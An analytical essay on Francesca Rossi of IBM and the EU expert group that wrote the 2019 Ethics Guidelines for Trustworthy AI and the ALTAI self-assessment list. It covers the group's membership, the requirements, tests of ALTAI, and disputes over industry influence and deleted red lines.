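# Francesca Rossi, IBM and the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

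## The expert group of 2018 and Rossi's place in it

Francesca Rossi is an Italian computer scientist and IBM's global leader for AI ethics. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed her to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), 52 people from universities, companies and civil society who advised the Commission on AI until July 2020. The group's main publications were the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019 (the Guidelines), which set out seven requirements for AI systems, and the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) of July 2020, a questionnaire that organisations can use to check their own systems. Neither text is law, though the Commission drew on the Guidelines when it prepared the AI Act, the binding regulation the EU adopted in 2024. Close to half of the members came from industry, and people still disagree about how those members influenced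 the text. Rossi's case doesn't clearly support either side, since she had spent most of her career as a professor but sat in the group as an IBM employee.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the ministers of the member states then amend and adopt. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the HLEG for the Commission, put the number of active expert groups advising it at around 700. These groups write opinions and reports. Smuha (2019) points out in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that they cannot make binding rules, and the Commission is free to disregard their advice. The Commission rarely responds to an expert report with a Communication, a formal policy statement that all the commissioners must agree on.

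The European Commission supported the Guidelines' seven requirements on the day the Guidelines came out. Its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them, while making clear that the Guidelines create no new legal obligations. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the Guidelines, whereas a regulator can fine one that breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which applies to AI systems as it does to any other software.

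Critics of the December 2018 draft faulted the group for producing voluntary guidance. Smuha answers that they should have criticized the Commission, which had explicitly asked for that. This seems right as a defense of the members, but it leaves open whether the Commission should have asked for something else.

The Commission had asked the group for two documents. The Guidelines were for people who build, deploy or use AI. The second, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, was for EU institutions and national governments, and there the group could say where the law ought to change. In June 2019, it used the Recommendations to urge the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on human lives. A member could therefore work on voluntary guidance in the Guidelines and favour binding rules in the Recommendations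 without contradiction.

The brief was also commercial from the beginning. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) record that Khalil Rouhana, the official who opened the session, told members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in AI investment and had to catch up. He stressed fundamental rights and European values in the same introduction.

The Commission's register lists the HLEG as an "informal, temporary" group. Its successors have a more formal status. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts and an Advisory Forum of 174 members to help it apply the AI Act.

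### Selection and timetable

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, issued in March 2018, sought up to 30 people with proven competence in AI or a related field, from law and ethics to labour economics, and offered travel expenses but no pay. By June the planned group had grown to 52. Officials chose the members from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, which listed IBM among the employers, along with Google, Bosch, SAP and others. Smuha explains that companies were included because they would have to implement the Guidelines voluntarily. Thierry Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, told the European Parliament that the Commission had drawn on a reserve list to replace members who left over the two years, and that the group finished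 with 50.

The Commission had hoped for draft guidelines by the summer of 2018, but the group first met only on 27 June, in Brussels, with the Finnish executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä as chair. It released a draft on 18 December. Anyone could comment for six weeks through the European AI Alliance, an online forum the Commission had set up alongside the group. The draft received more than 500 comments. The group delivered its revised text to the Commission in March 2019 and published it on 8 April.

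Nine months was very little time for 52 people to write two reports, and Smuha concedes that members complained about it too. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science in Vienna and a member of the group, described its discussions in early 2019 as "intense, difficult and at times emotional". In the final hour of the final meeting, members were still arguing over whether to list artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can) among the long-term risks.

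The assessment list in the Guidelines suffered most from the schedule. Members had wanted to test it on real cases before publication but had no time, so they proposed a pilot phase, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The Commission, which had meanwhile received the policy recommendations, extended the group's mandate by a year. The group's work ended with the publication of the revised list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020) announced it the same day and was published by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose director-general was a member of the group.

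### From Padua to IBM

Rossi spent 25 years in academia by her own count, or 22 by IBM's, and for much of that time was a professor of computer science at the University of Padua. The OECD's *Francesca Rossi*, a profile page, lists her fields as constraint reasoning, preferences, multi-agent systems and computational social choice, which is the study of how to combine many individuals' preferences into one decision. She has published more than 200 papers and served as president of IJCAI, one of the main international AI conferences.

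Rossi's interest in ethics came later. In the Carnegie Council's podcast interview *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), she traced it to her 2015 sabbatical at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, which brings together 50 fellows a year from all disciplines. She was the only computer scientist. The other fellows had no interest in her latest theorem and instead asked how AI would affect people's lives and work, questions she realised she had hardly considered. The same year she joined the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

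After Radcliffe she went to IBM. She told the Carnegie Council that she made the move because a company with a strong research arm would let her keep publishing and also have "an impact on the responsible use of this technology in practice", which a university could not offer. She gave this account several years later, in conversation with a friend and while still employed by IBM, so it is not neutral. But it fits what she did at IBM, where she worked on company policy, dealt with policymakers and continued to do research.

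IBM sells AI to organisations that use it in their own operations and services, rather than to consumers. A bank or insurer that buys such a system has to answer to its customers for what the system does, so IBM has a commercial interest in being a supplier that clients can trust.

### Rossi's status and role in the group

Applicants could join the HLEG in three ways. Some applied in a personal capacity; they had to act independently and in the public interest, and to declare any interests that might conflict with that. Others applied to represent an interest shared by several organisations. An organisation such as a company or a trade union could also become a member itself and send a representative. As a representative, Rossi would have filled IBM's seat, but as a personal member she would have had no obligation to the company in meetings. The Commission would also have had to assess a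 personal member's job at IBM for a conflict of interest.

The Commission's papers on the group's meetings do not show whether Rossi was appointed in a personal capacity. The minutes of 27 June 2018 list her, like every other member present, without an employer. The group's rules required the Commission to publish each member's category in its register of expert groups, but the copy of the entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has no list of members. The declarations of interest would help, since only members appointed in a personal capacity had to file them. However, a member of the public who asked the Commission for them, in AsktheEU's *AI HLEG declarations of interest*, complained that they were missing from the register. Press reports and official tallies that place members in "industry" do not answer the question either, because they go by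 employer, and somebody from IBM would probably be counted there whatever the legal basis of the appointment.

In *Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence*, Rossi (2019) described herself as IBM's AI ethics leader, a professor on leave from Padua, and a member of the HLEG, in that order.

Her working group is equally uncertain. The HLEG had two, one for the Guidelines under Nozha Boujemaa and one for the policy recommendations under Barry O'Sullivan, and the minutes do not record who belonged to which. Twelve smaller subgroups did the writing, each with two rapporteurs who led the drafting. The slides for the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) in Helsinki that October list all the rapporteurs by first name, 21 people for 24 posts, and none is called Francesca. The European Commission's agenda for the following meeting, on 8 November, does not mention a Francesca either. So Rossi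 did not lead the drafting of any of these sections in the autumn of 2018, but neither did most of her colleagues, and it would be a mistake to read much into it.

Even so, she may well have written parts of the text. The closing slides of the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) of 8 November contain a request for every member to join the core writing team of two subgroups, because the rapporteurs needed more written contributions. The slides do not show which teams each member joined.

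Rossi may also have worked on the HLEG's definition of AI, which would have been an obvious job for an AI researcher of her standing. The November agenda mentions an "AI Definition group" without naming its leader, and in December the HLEG issued a short paper explaining what AI is. In that paper, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018), biased training data is data that is "not balanced or inclusive enough", and seven weeks later Rossi wrote of data that is "not balanced and inclusive enough". I would not base a conclusion on this hint, because the paper carries no individual names, the phrase is hardly unusual in the field, and she could have picked it up from reading the paper.

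According to Smuha, every member of the group, including Rossi, signed the Guidelines, and none used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. However, the group noted on the first page that members did not necessarily agree with every statement, so Rossi's signature shows that she accepted the document as a whole. What she argued for in the meetings cannot be established with the same confidence, because the *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* made deliberations confidential.

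### The essay of February 2019

Rossi published an essay setting out her views in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs* on 6 February 2019, between the group's December draft and its April text.

It starts from the premise that distrust holds AI back. People worry about systems that cannot explain their decisions, that discriminate, or that leave nobody accountable when something goes wrong, and Rossi argues that many will neither fully adopt AI nor benefit from it until they get answers. Her evidence is a survey by IBM's own Institute for Business Value, in which 82 percent of enterprises were considering or moving ahead with AI, while 60 percent feared liability problems and 63 percent lacked the skills. These figures support her argument less than she suggests, because a company's fear of lawsuits or difficulty finding engineers is a different reason to hesitate from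 a patient's or a borrower's distrust of a machine.

Rossi holds that people must be able to trust the producers of the technology as well as the technology itself, and that producers have to earn this trust by being open about how they use data and about their design choices. She proposes software that detects bias, explanations suited to users, and a "factsheet" in which developers record a system's training data, performance and handling of bias. Nearly all her examples are IBM products or proposals, which an IBM employee would naturally know best, but they make the essay partly an advertisement.

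She says little about regulation. She credits the GDPR with giving people some fundamental rights over their data, and wants standards, good practice, guidelines and incentives to be used alongside "hard laws" to steer AI. She does not say which uses of AI the law should bind or which she would forbid, although a subgroup of the HLEG was working on that question. But she also commends a white paper she co-wrote for AI4People, a European ethics initiative, with recommendations for auditing, redress for people harmed, and a new EU oversight agency, so she evidently did not want to leave everything to companies.

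This essay has parallels with the expert group's discussions, but they do not establish that Rossi influenced the Guidelines. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) summarises a discussion in which participants said that trust extends to the makers of a technology, and that factsheets could make AI systems more trusted. IBM had published its factsheet proposal the month before. But the summary names no speakers, and the workshop was also open to observers, reserve-list members and invited experts. The belief that people will not use AI they do not trust was already widespread, and Commission officials had included it in their introduction to the same discussion. The essay appeared more than four months after the workshop, so Rossi could have brought these ideas to the group or taken them from it.

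## The seven requirements and the self-assessment list

The group based the Guidelines on the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and Charter. It drew four ethical principles from those rights, turned the principles into seven requirements for AI systems, and wrote assessment questions for each requirement.

The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) repeats this definition. The Guidelines deal almost entirely with ethics and robustness. The group reminded readers to obey the law but gave no legal advice.

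### From rights to principles

The rights fall into five groups: human dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality, and citizens' rights. They were a convenient starting point for 52 people with different moral views, since every member state had already agreed to them. But the Charter mainly binds the EU and its governments, while companies develop most AI. The principles restate the rights as duties that anyone who builds or uses AI can take on.

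Respect for human autonomy means a system should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and should leave them able to make their own decisions. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm, with special attention to vulnerable people such as children. Fairness includes equal treatment and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. Explicability means an organisation is open about what a system is for and can explain its decisions to the people they affect. Some machine-learning models are too opaque to explain in this way, so the group wanted substitutes, such as records that let an outsider trace what the system did.

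These principles closely resemble those in the 2018 AI4People white paper, which Rossi wrote with twelve others under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They compared 47 principles from six earlier documents and found that most fitted under four headings from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice. They added explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it.

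The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* used all five principles. The final text changed non-maleficence to prevention of harm and justice to fairness, and it dropped beneficence. Part of that principle remains in the sixth requirement, under which AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations. The change still matters to developers because they no longer face a separate principle of doing good.

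The Guidelines cite the white paper in a footnote, and the group probably took the unusual word "explicability" from it. So AI4People influenced the Guidelines. The white paper was not an IBM document, however, and Rossi's share in that influence is harder to judge because three of her co-authors, Floridi, Raja Chatila and Virginia Dignum, also sat in the HLEG.

### What the requirements demand

Each requirement covers several topics. The table gives one concrete demand for each.

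| Requirement | One thing a developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Decide when and how a person can intervene |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prepare a fallback plan for when the system fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Control who has access to the data |
| Transparency | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Make the system usable for people with disabilities |
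| Societal and environmental well-being | Examine how much energy training consumes |
| Accountability | Let auditors assess the data, algorithms and design |

Some of these demands overlap with existing law. The GDPR, for example, already requires companies that handle personal data to control access to it. But the demand about energy use went well beyond what the law required of most developers in 2019.

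Human oversight does not have to mean that a person can intervene in every decision. The group distinguished three forms: a human in the loop can intervene in every decision, a human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation, and a human in command decides whether and how to use the system. ALTAI's glossary says that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. As a rule of thumb, it adds, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs.

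### When principles conflict

The principles can conflict. The group's example was predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Such a system might prevent harm, but it may also involve surveillance that restricts people's freedom and privacy. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's commentary on Inside Privacy, noted that the final text discusses such conflicts more than the draft did.

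The group did not rank the principles. It asked organisations to identify the interests and values at stake, weigh the risks each option poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document their choice and the reasons for it. Some things, including human dignity, could not be traded off. The Guidelines say that if no acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form.

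This procedure makes a trade-off harder to hide because somebody has to write it down. But the organisation that wants to deploy the system also weighs the trade-off, and it can usually find a reason to proceed. When the group adapted this passage for the accountability section of ALTAI, it kept the advice to identify, weigh and document trade-offs but dropped the sentence about not going ahead.

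### From the pilot list to ALTAI

During the five-month pilot of the assessment list, anyone who registered could fill in a survey, and the group held fifty in-depth interviews with selected organisations. People could also send comments and examples of good practice through the European AI Alliance. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

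They found fault with the list's feasibility, content and structure, and with its relation to existing rules. According to the AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to the online version, the group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and made the wording more consistent. It also used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation, and separated legal obligations from recommendations. Users of the online version can skip questions that their earlier answers made irrelevant. AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tool* credits this version to the group's vice-chair, Barry O'Sullivan, and his team at University College Cork.

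ALTAI's credits show which parts of the text Rossi worked on, which the papers on the Guidelines do not. Catelijne Muller and Andrea Renda led the revision, and smaller teams took on the individual requirements. Rossi revised the section on *Diversity, Non-discrimination and Fairness* with Klaus Höckner, from an Austrian association for blind and partially sighted people, and the glossary with Nicolas Petit, a law professor at Liège. The credits don't show who wrote which sentence, and they concern the 2020 list rather than the Guidelines.

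In its glossary entry on "accountability", ALTAI suggests that some technology firms may stay out of facial recognition for ethical reasons even though no law forbids it. IBM had taken a similar step in June 2020, a month before ALTAI appeared, when it announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. The entry names no company, however, and Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on sales to the police in the same week as IBM's announcement.

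### A bank fills in the list

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict how likely each new applicant for a consumer loan is to repay.

Before using ALTAI, the bank should assess how the system affects fundamental rights. The AI HLEG's *Fundamental Rights* suggests questions for this, including whether the system might discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age, disability or property. Property is a difficult ground for a lender, which has to distinguish between people who can repay and people who can't. The bank also has to consider whether it needs a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR is likely to require one for profiling of this kind, even though the list itself is voluntary.

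Under technical robustness, the bank has to say whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences. It could, because a wrong score may deny a reliable borrower a loan or leave someone else with a debt they can't pay. The bank also has to say whether the training data is complete and representative of the setting where the system will operate. This should worry the bank, because it knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. If its loan officers used to refuse too many applicants from one district, the mistake won't show up in the data.

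The section that Rossi and Höckner revised requires the bank to examine its definition of fairness, including whether it considered other definitions, consulted the people affected, and chose a way to measure the result. Imagine two groups of 100 applicants, in which 80 people from group A and 60 from group B would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people. This is fair in one sense, because every creditworthy applicant gets a loan, but the approval rates are 80 and 60 percent. If the bank instead approves 70 from each group, the rates are equal, but it has refused ten people in group A who would have repaid and lent to ten in group B who will default. Better software can't remove this conflict between definitions. ALTAI makes the bank notice that it has chosen a definition, but doesn't prescribe one.

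Questions on work come under societal and environmental well-being. The bank has to say whether it informed and consulted its staff and their representatives before it introduced the system, and whether the system might erode staff skills. A loan officer who spends five years approving the computer's suggestions may no longer be able to tell when one is wrong, and would then be unable to provide the human oversight that the first requirement calls for.

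The accountability questions cover whether independent auditors could examine the system, whether outsiders can report a suspected bias, and whether the bank has built in "redress by design". Redress by design means planning from the start how to detect and correct wrong decisions, including those made when the system works as intended. For a refused applicant, it might mean a review by an employee with the authority to overturn the score.

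Some questions require little of an organisation, such as whether it considered setting up an ethics review board. A bank that discussed the idea for ten minutes and dropped it could truthfully answer yes. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions and warns that yes-or-no answers are not enough, because designers need to justify the measures they chose.

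At the end, the bank receives recommendations and a chart of how well it meets each of the seven requirements. The AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI* says that the chart reflects the organisation's own assessment. There is no pass mark. Nobody outside the bank checks the answers, and the results are confidential, so a refused applicant can't ask to see them through the tool. The experts do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements, and a bank that scores badly can still launch the system without breaking any ALTAI rule.

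A careless or dishonest bank could produce a better chart with less work than a conscientious one, though the conscientious bank would still learn something useful, such as the gap in its data about refused applicants.

### Tests on real systems

Published tests suggest that teams can use the list, but give less evidence that it improves their systems. In *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026), researchers applied ALTAI to AgeX, their own software for estimating age from dental X-rays. Its lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. In response to the human agency score, they added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy. They also set out general aims for reducing environmental harm and decided that the other five areas needed no changes.

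The exercise prompted the developers to act, but a disclaimer is a small remedy because it doesn't give the person in the X-ray any way to challenge the estimate. That could matter a great deal if an authority used the estimate to decide whether the person was a minor.

*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* tested ALTAI on an industrial system with a voice assistant. A team with both business and technical backgrounds completed the online questionnaire. Privacy scored highest, and the same two areas scored lower. The tool produced no recommendations for those two areas, where the team most needed them, and the researchers thought limitations of ALTAI might be the cause. *E-LENS* (2025) also reports that ALTAI lacks actionable recommendations, especially for industry.

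A study of medical X-rays shows more clearly what a checklist can miss. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), researchers built an interface that showed specialists the system's prediction and an explanation of it, and asked them to rate how far they trusted the two. The interface met ALTAI's requirement on human agency and oversight because it told users clearly that they were dealing with AI. But the specialists' answers showed that they did not fully trust the system, and the researchers sent it back to the first phase of development.

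In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) tried ALTAI on a driver-assistance system that was still in development. They found most of it applicable, but thought they could disregard parts of the sections on human agency and transparency. They recommended versions for different industries and different stages of a product's life. They also asked for less redundancy, although the HLEG had already tried to remove overlaps after the pilot.

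Partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, were more satisfied. In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, they described the tool as reliable and easy to use. This suggests that it is convenient, but a stronger test of its scores would be for an independent team to assess the same system without seeing the developers' answers, and then to compare the two assessments.

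People still build on the list. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) uses ALTAI's requirements in a training framework and classifies the measures organisations can take as technical, organisational or both. This could help with the shortage of practical advice, but the self-assessments would still have no outside check.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the HLEG, objected to the idea of trustworthy AI. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. He also warned that an unethical company or government can do more harm if it acquires good, robust AI.

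The conceptual part of the objection depends on the difference between trust and reliance. If a bridge we rely on collapses, the bridge hasn't betrayed us, though an engineer who ignored the cracks may have. On this view, a loan-scoring model can be accurate or inaccurate, but the question of trust applies to the bank that uses it.

The Guidelines partly answer Metzinger's objection, because they apply "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. ALTAI's glossary, which Rossi helped revise, uses the word the same way. Rossi's essay had already made the same point about AI's producers.

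But "as well as" still implies that the machine is something to trust. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) identifies this as an assumption behind the Guidelines that needs defending. The group could have avoided the assumption by calling systems reliable, which the glossary defines separately as behaving as expected, even in new situations. The group could answer that "trustworthy" is just its label for lawful, ethical and robust AI, and that a label can't be false. That answer works for readers who know the definition, but a customer who sees the word in an advertisement will probably take it in its ordinary sense.

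Metzinger's practical worry is harder to answer, because ALTAI relies on the honesty of whoever fills it in. A trustworthy bank will probably answer truthfully, but an untrustworthy one can give itself high marks, and no one can tell the two apart from the completed list alone.

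## The dispute over industry influence

Critics of the HLEG make three complaints about industry: that companies held too many seats, that they used those seats to weaken the Guidelines, and that the exercise postponed binding law. Each complaint could be true without the others. A group full of company employees could still write a strict text, and governments could use even a strict text as an excuse not to legislate.

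### Who had the seats

The journalists Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta interviewed members of the group around the time the Guidelines came out, and the research organisation AlgorithmWatch republished their report, *No red lines*, in English. The journalists counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 with trade associations, which is half of the 52. They counted ten members from consumer and civil-rights bodies and only four ethicists.

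Other counts differ slightly. Metzinger gave one in March 2019, in slides on the European Parliament's website. EUobserver gave another in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), an investigation of members' links to technology companies. Breton supplied the Commission's figures for the 50 people who were members at the end.

| Count | Industry | Academia | Civil society and public bodies | Total |
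|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's slides, European Parliament | 23 | 19 | 10 | 52 |
| EUobserver | 26 | 21 | 9 (6 and 3) | 56 |
| Breton | 23 | 17 | 10 (6 and 4) | 50 |

EUobserver's total is larger than the group itself, probably because it includes replacement members. Breton's figures are the most useful because they split the ten into six members from civil society and four from government agencies and public authorities. The critics who credited consumer and civil-rights bodies with ten seats therefore seem to have weakened their own case by overstating those bodies' share. The digital-rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, exaggerated industry's share when it referred to a "majority of business representatives" in *Laying down the law on AI*. None of these counts puts industry above half.

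Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out that some companies were represented more than once. The German software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and by the group's chair, Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. IBM also had a second connection through DIGITALEUROPE's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a former IBM executive. But past employment is a much weaker link than a current board seat, and by 2018 she was representing an association of 65 large companies.

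EUobserver reported that the European Trade Union Confederation obtained a seat on the expert group only when one of its member unions withdrew to make room. The news site also cited internal documents showing that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies.

Breton said the group had to advise on research, deployment and business as well as ethics, so the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. That is a fair reason for inviting BMW, Orange and Zalando as well as Google. It doesn't explain why consumers, workers and everyone else outside business and universities got only six seats, since their interests also vary by sector.

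### Money from technology companies

EUobserver also found that at least nine members who did not work for companies belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology firms, often worth millions of euros. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and the New Statesman (2019) had already reported on technology companies' support for ethics research at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he worked. Andrea Renda, who later helped lead the revision of ALTAI, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group.

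Both men denied a conflict of interest. Floridi said that funders had no influence on his research or advice. Renda said that Google had played no part in choosing him and had never interfered with his work. Mohamed Abdalla, a Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, argues that industry money can produce too many friendly experts even if they are all sincere and it changes nobody's mind, because academics who dislike the industry are less likely to apply for the posts it pays for.

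Still, funding did not reliably predict how members behaved. EUobserver lists the Technical University of Vienna, where Köszegi teaches, among the institutions with industry ties, yet she was critical when Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's ethics principles into the EU text. She recalled that she had no objection to the principles, but that Google's practices made people angry and the group refused. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, but it pushed for regulation and red lines.

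Outsiders can't check much of this. Breton told the European Parliament that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations of interest of members appointed in a personal capacity. EUobserver reports that the Commission refused a request to release the declarations because they contained personal data.

### How the red lines disappeared

The complaint about the text goes back to the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that this task was given to him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and covert AI, meaning systems that conceal that they are machines.

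Metzinger says industry members then pressed the group to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". He told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä instructed him to remove any reference to non-negotiable uses, and that industry representatives had said "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pachl said that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta, but told the magazine WIRED that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted towards industry.

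Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side, so their accounts are one-sided, but they spoke on the record and agree with each other. Their accounts are decent evidence that industry members wanted the words removed and succeeded. The evidence for the ultimatum is weaker because Metzinger is the only named source for it.

Smuha argues that no group of stakeholders could impose its views, because the HLEG adopted its documents by consensus. Consensus does prevent a group from forcing something in, but it also lets any large bloc keep something out by credibly threatening to walk away. A vote, which the rules allowed if consensus failed, would not have helped Metzinger much either, since 26 of the 52 members could block a simple majority.

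Nobody has publicly connected Rossi with the deletion. Klöver and Fanta name IBM in a sub-heading but single out only Bonefeld-Dahl, and neither Metzinger nor Pachl mentions Rossi in these accounts. Rossi has made no known public statement on the red lines. Her employment at a company in the bloc that reportedly objected is not enough to attribute any part of the deletion to her.

The deletion also happened earlier than Klöver and Fanta's report suggests. The AI HLEG's draft of December 2018 already used the heading "critical concerns", as WIRED noted in an article republished by the Michael Dukakis Institute as *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. Microsoft, which had no seat of its own, praised the group in a public comment for choosing "concerns" over "red lines". Because the comment came after the change, it shows that Microsoft approved of the wording but doesn't establish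 that the company was responsible for it.

Under that heading, the group admitted that its members disagreed about how serious the concerns were. They wrote that people must always know whether they are dealing with a machine and should ideally be able to opt out of being scored. They supported the European Parliament's call for a binding position on autonomous weapons, but said such weapons might also reduce collateral damage. The draft came closest to a ban in an earlier section on citizens' rights, which said, "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government."

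The final text omits that sentence but keeps all four concerns, and the group extended the one about scoring to private actors as well as public authorities. The changes after December therefore both weakened and strengthened the text, and the larger loss came before the public had seen any of it.

Metzinger's complaint that the final document contained no non-negotiable principles is slightly overstated. The group did declare some rights absolute, and he concedes in his own slides that there can be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off. But he has a point about how this works in practice. A red line forbids a specific use in advance, whereas an absolute principle leaves each organisation to judge whether its own system violates it. A government that wants to score its citizens, for example, is unlikely to conclude that doing so offends their dignity.

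### The argument over long-term risks

The December draft also contained a passage on possible long-term dangers, which was later deleted for a different reason. It gave three examples: conscious machines, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group called these speculative and very improbable on current knowledge, but argued that the potential harm justified some research. It explained the potential harm in long footnotes. For example, conscious machines might suffer, and a system that kept redesigning itself might lose the values its designers had given it.

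Virginia Dignum and Floridi, both academics, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in, according to Klöver and Fanta. The section was then cut to a footnote and a short paragraph, although Klöver and Fanta write that only the footnote remained. In the paragraph, the group recommends regular assessment of long-term concerns. The examples moved to the footnote, where the group says that some members take them seriously and many others consider them unrealistic.

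Smuha confirms that the disagreements over general AI and over whether to keep beneficence as a principle often did not follow stakeholder lines. Doubts about superintelligent machines were common among researchers in 2019, whether or not Google funded them, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that companies organised this threat to leave. Someone who suspects Floridi's funders could still object that he was not a neutral academic. The episode also shows that such a threat could work for two people as well as for a large bloc.

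### The case for the text

On the day of publication, Bonefeld-Dahl, who had co-led the drafting of the assessment list, defended the group as "very diverse" in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). She argued that companies and governments needed concrete, pragmatic guidance and a chance to test it before anyone based policy on it.

The case for including industry has some merit. Klöver and Fanta, who were critical of industry, found the Guidelines "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes that merely listed words like transparency and fairness. People who build systems know which records a developer can realistically keep and which tests are feasible, while philosophers would probably have had to guess. But technical expertise is much less relevant to whether a state should score its citizens, and industry members reportedly insisted on their position on questions of this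 kind.

In an op-ed extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, yet the best text in the world on the subject. He also called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped him with some passages that the group did not adopt, took a similar view. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he quotes Metzinger's judgement that the document's legal basis in European values was excellent, and that the damage lay in long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

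### Ethics washing

Metzinger's most serious charge was "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He accused companies of this, and also politicians, who could point to a committee of experts instead of passing a law.

Some commenters on the December draft had a related worry that it blurred the difference between obeying the law and behaving ethically, which might lead a company to treat legal duties as optional. Smuha reports that the group set up a small legal task force to review the text and remove this risk. The final definition of trustworthy AI therefore has "lawful" as a separate component, whereas the draft had combined law and ethics in one. The group also repeated that the Guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation.

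A disclaimer doesn't settle what a document is for. Smuha's better argument is that the Commission had never suspended lawmaking and was speeding up reviews of existing laws to see whether they were adequate for AI. Access Now demanded binding rules, but it also argued in the group's favour that lawmakers could turn the Guidelines into regulation more easily than a free-standing code of ethics, because the Guidelines rest on rights already enforceable in the EU.

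The timetable partly supports the charge. In November 2018 the group broke off its discussion of legislation because members feared that the Guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta observed that this suited DIGITALEUROPE and its companies. But the interruption was temporary. In the December draft the group expected to deliver its Policy and Investment Recommendations in May 2019, and it published them on 26 June.

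### From recommendations to law

The Recommendations restored part of what the Guidelines had lost. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by members of the group, lists a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals as its first highlight and restraint in mass surveillance as its second. A Verge article, which Access Now reposted as *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, counted these among the report's few concrete proposals. The group also asked the Commission to develop criteria for "red lines", a phrase that had previously been forbidden.

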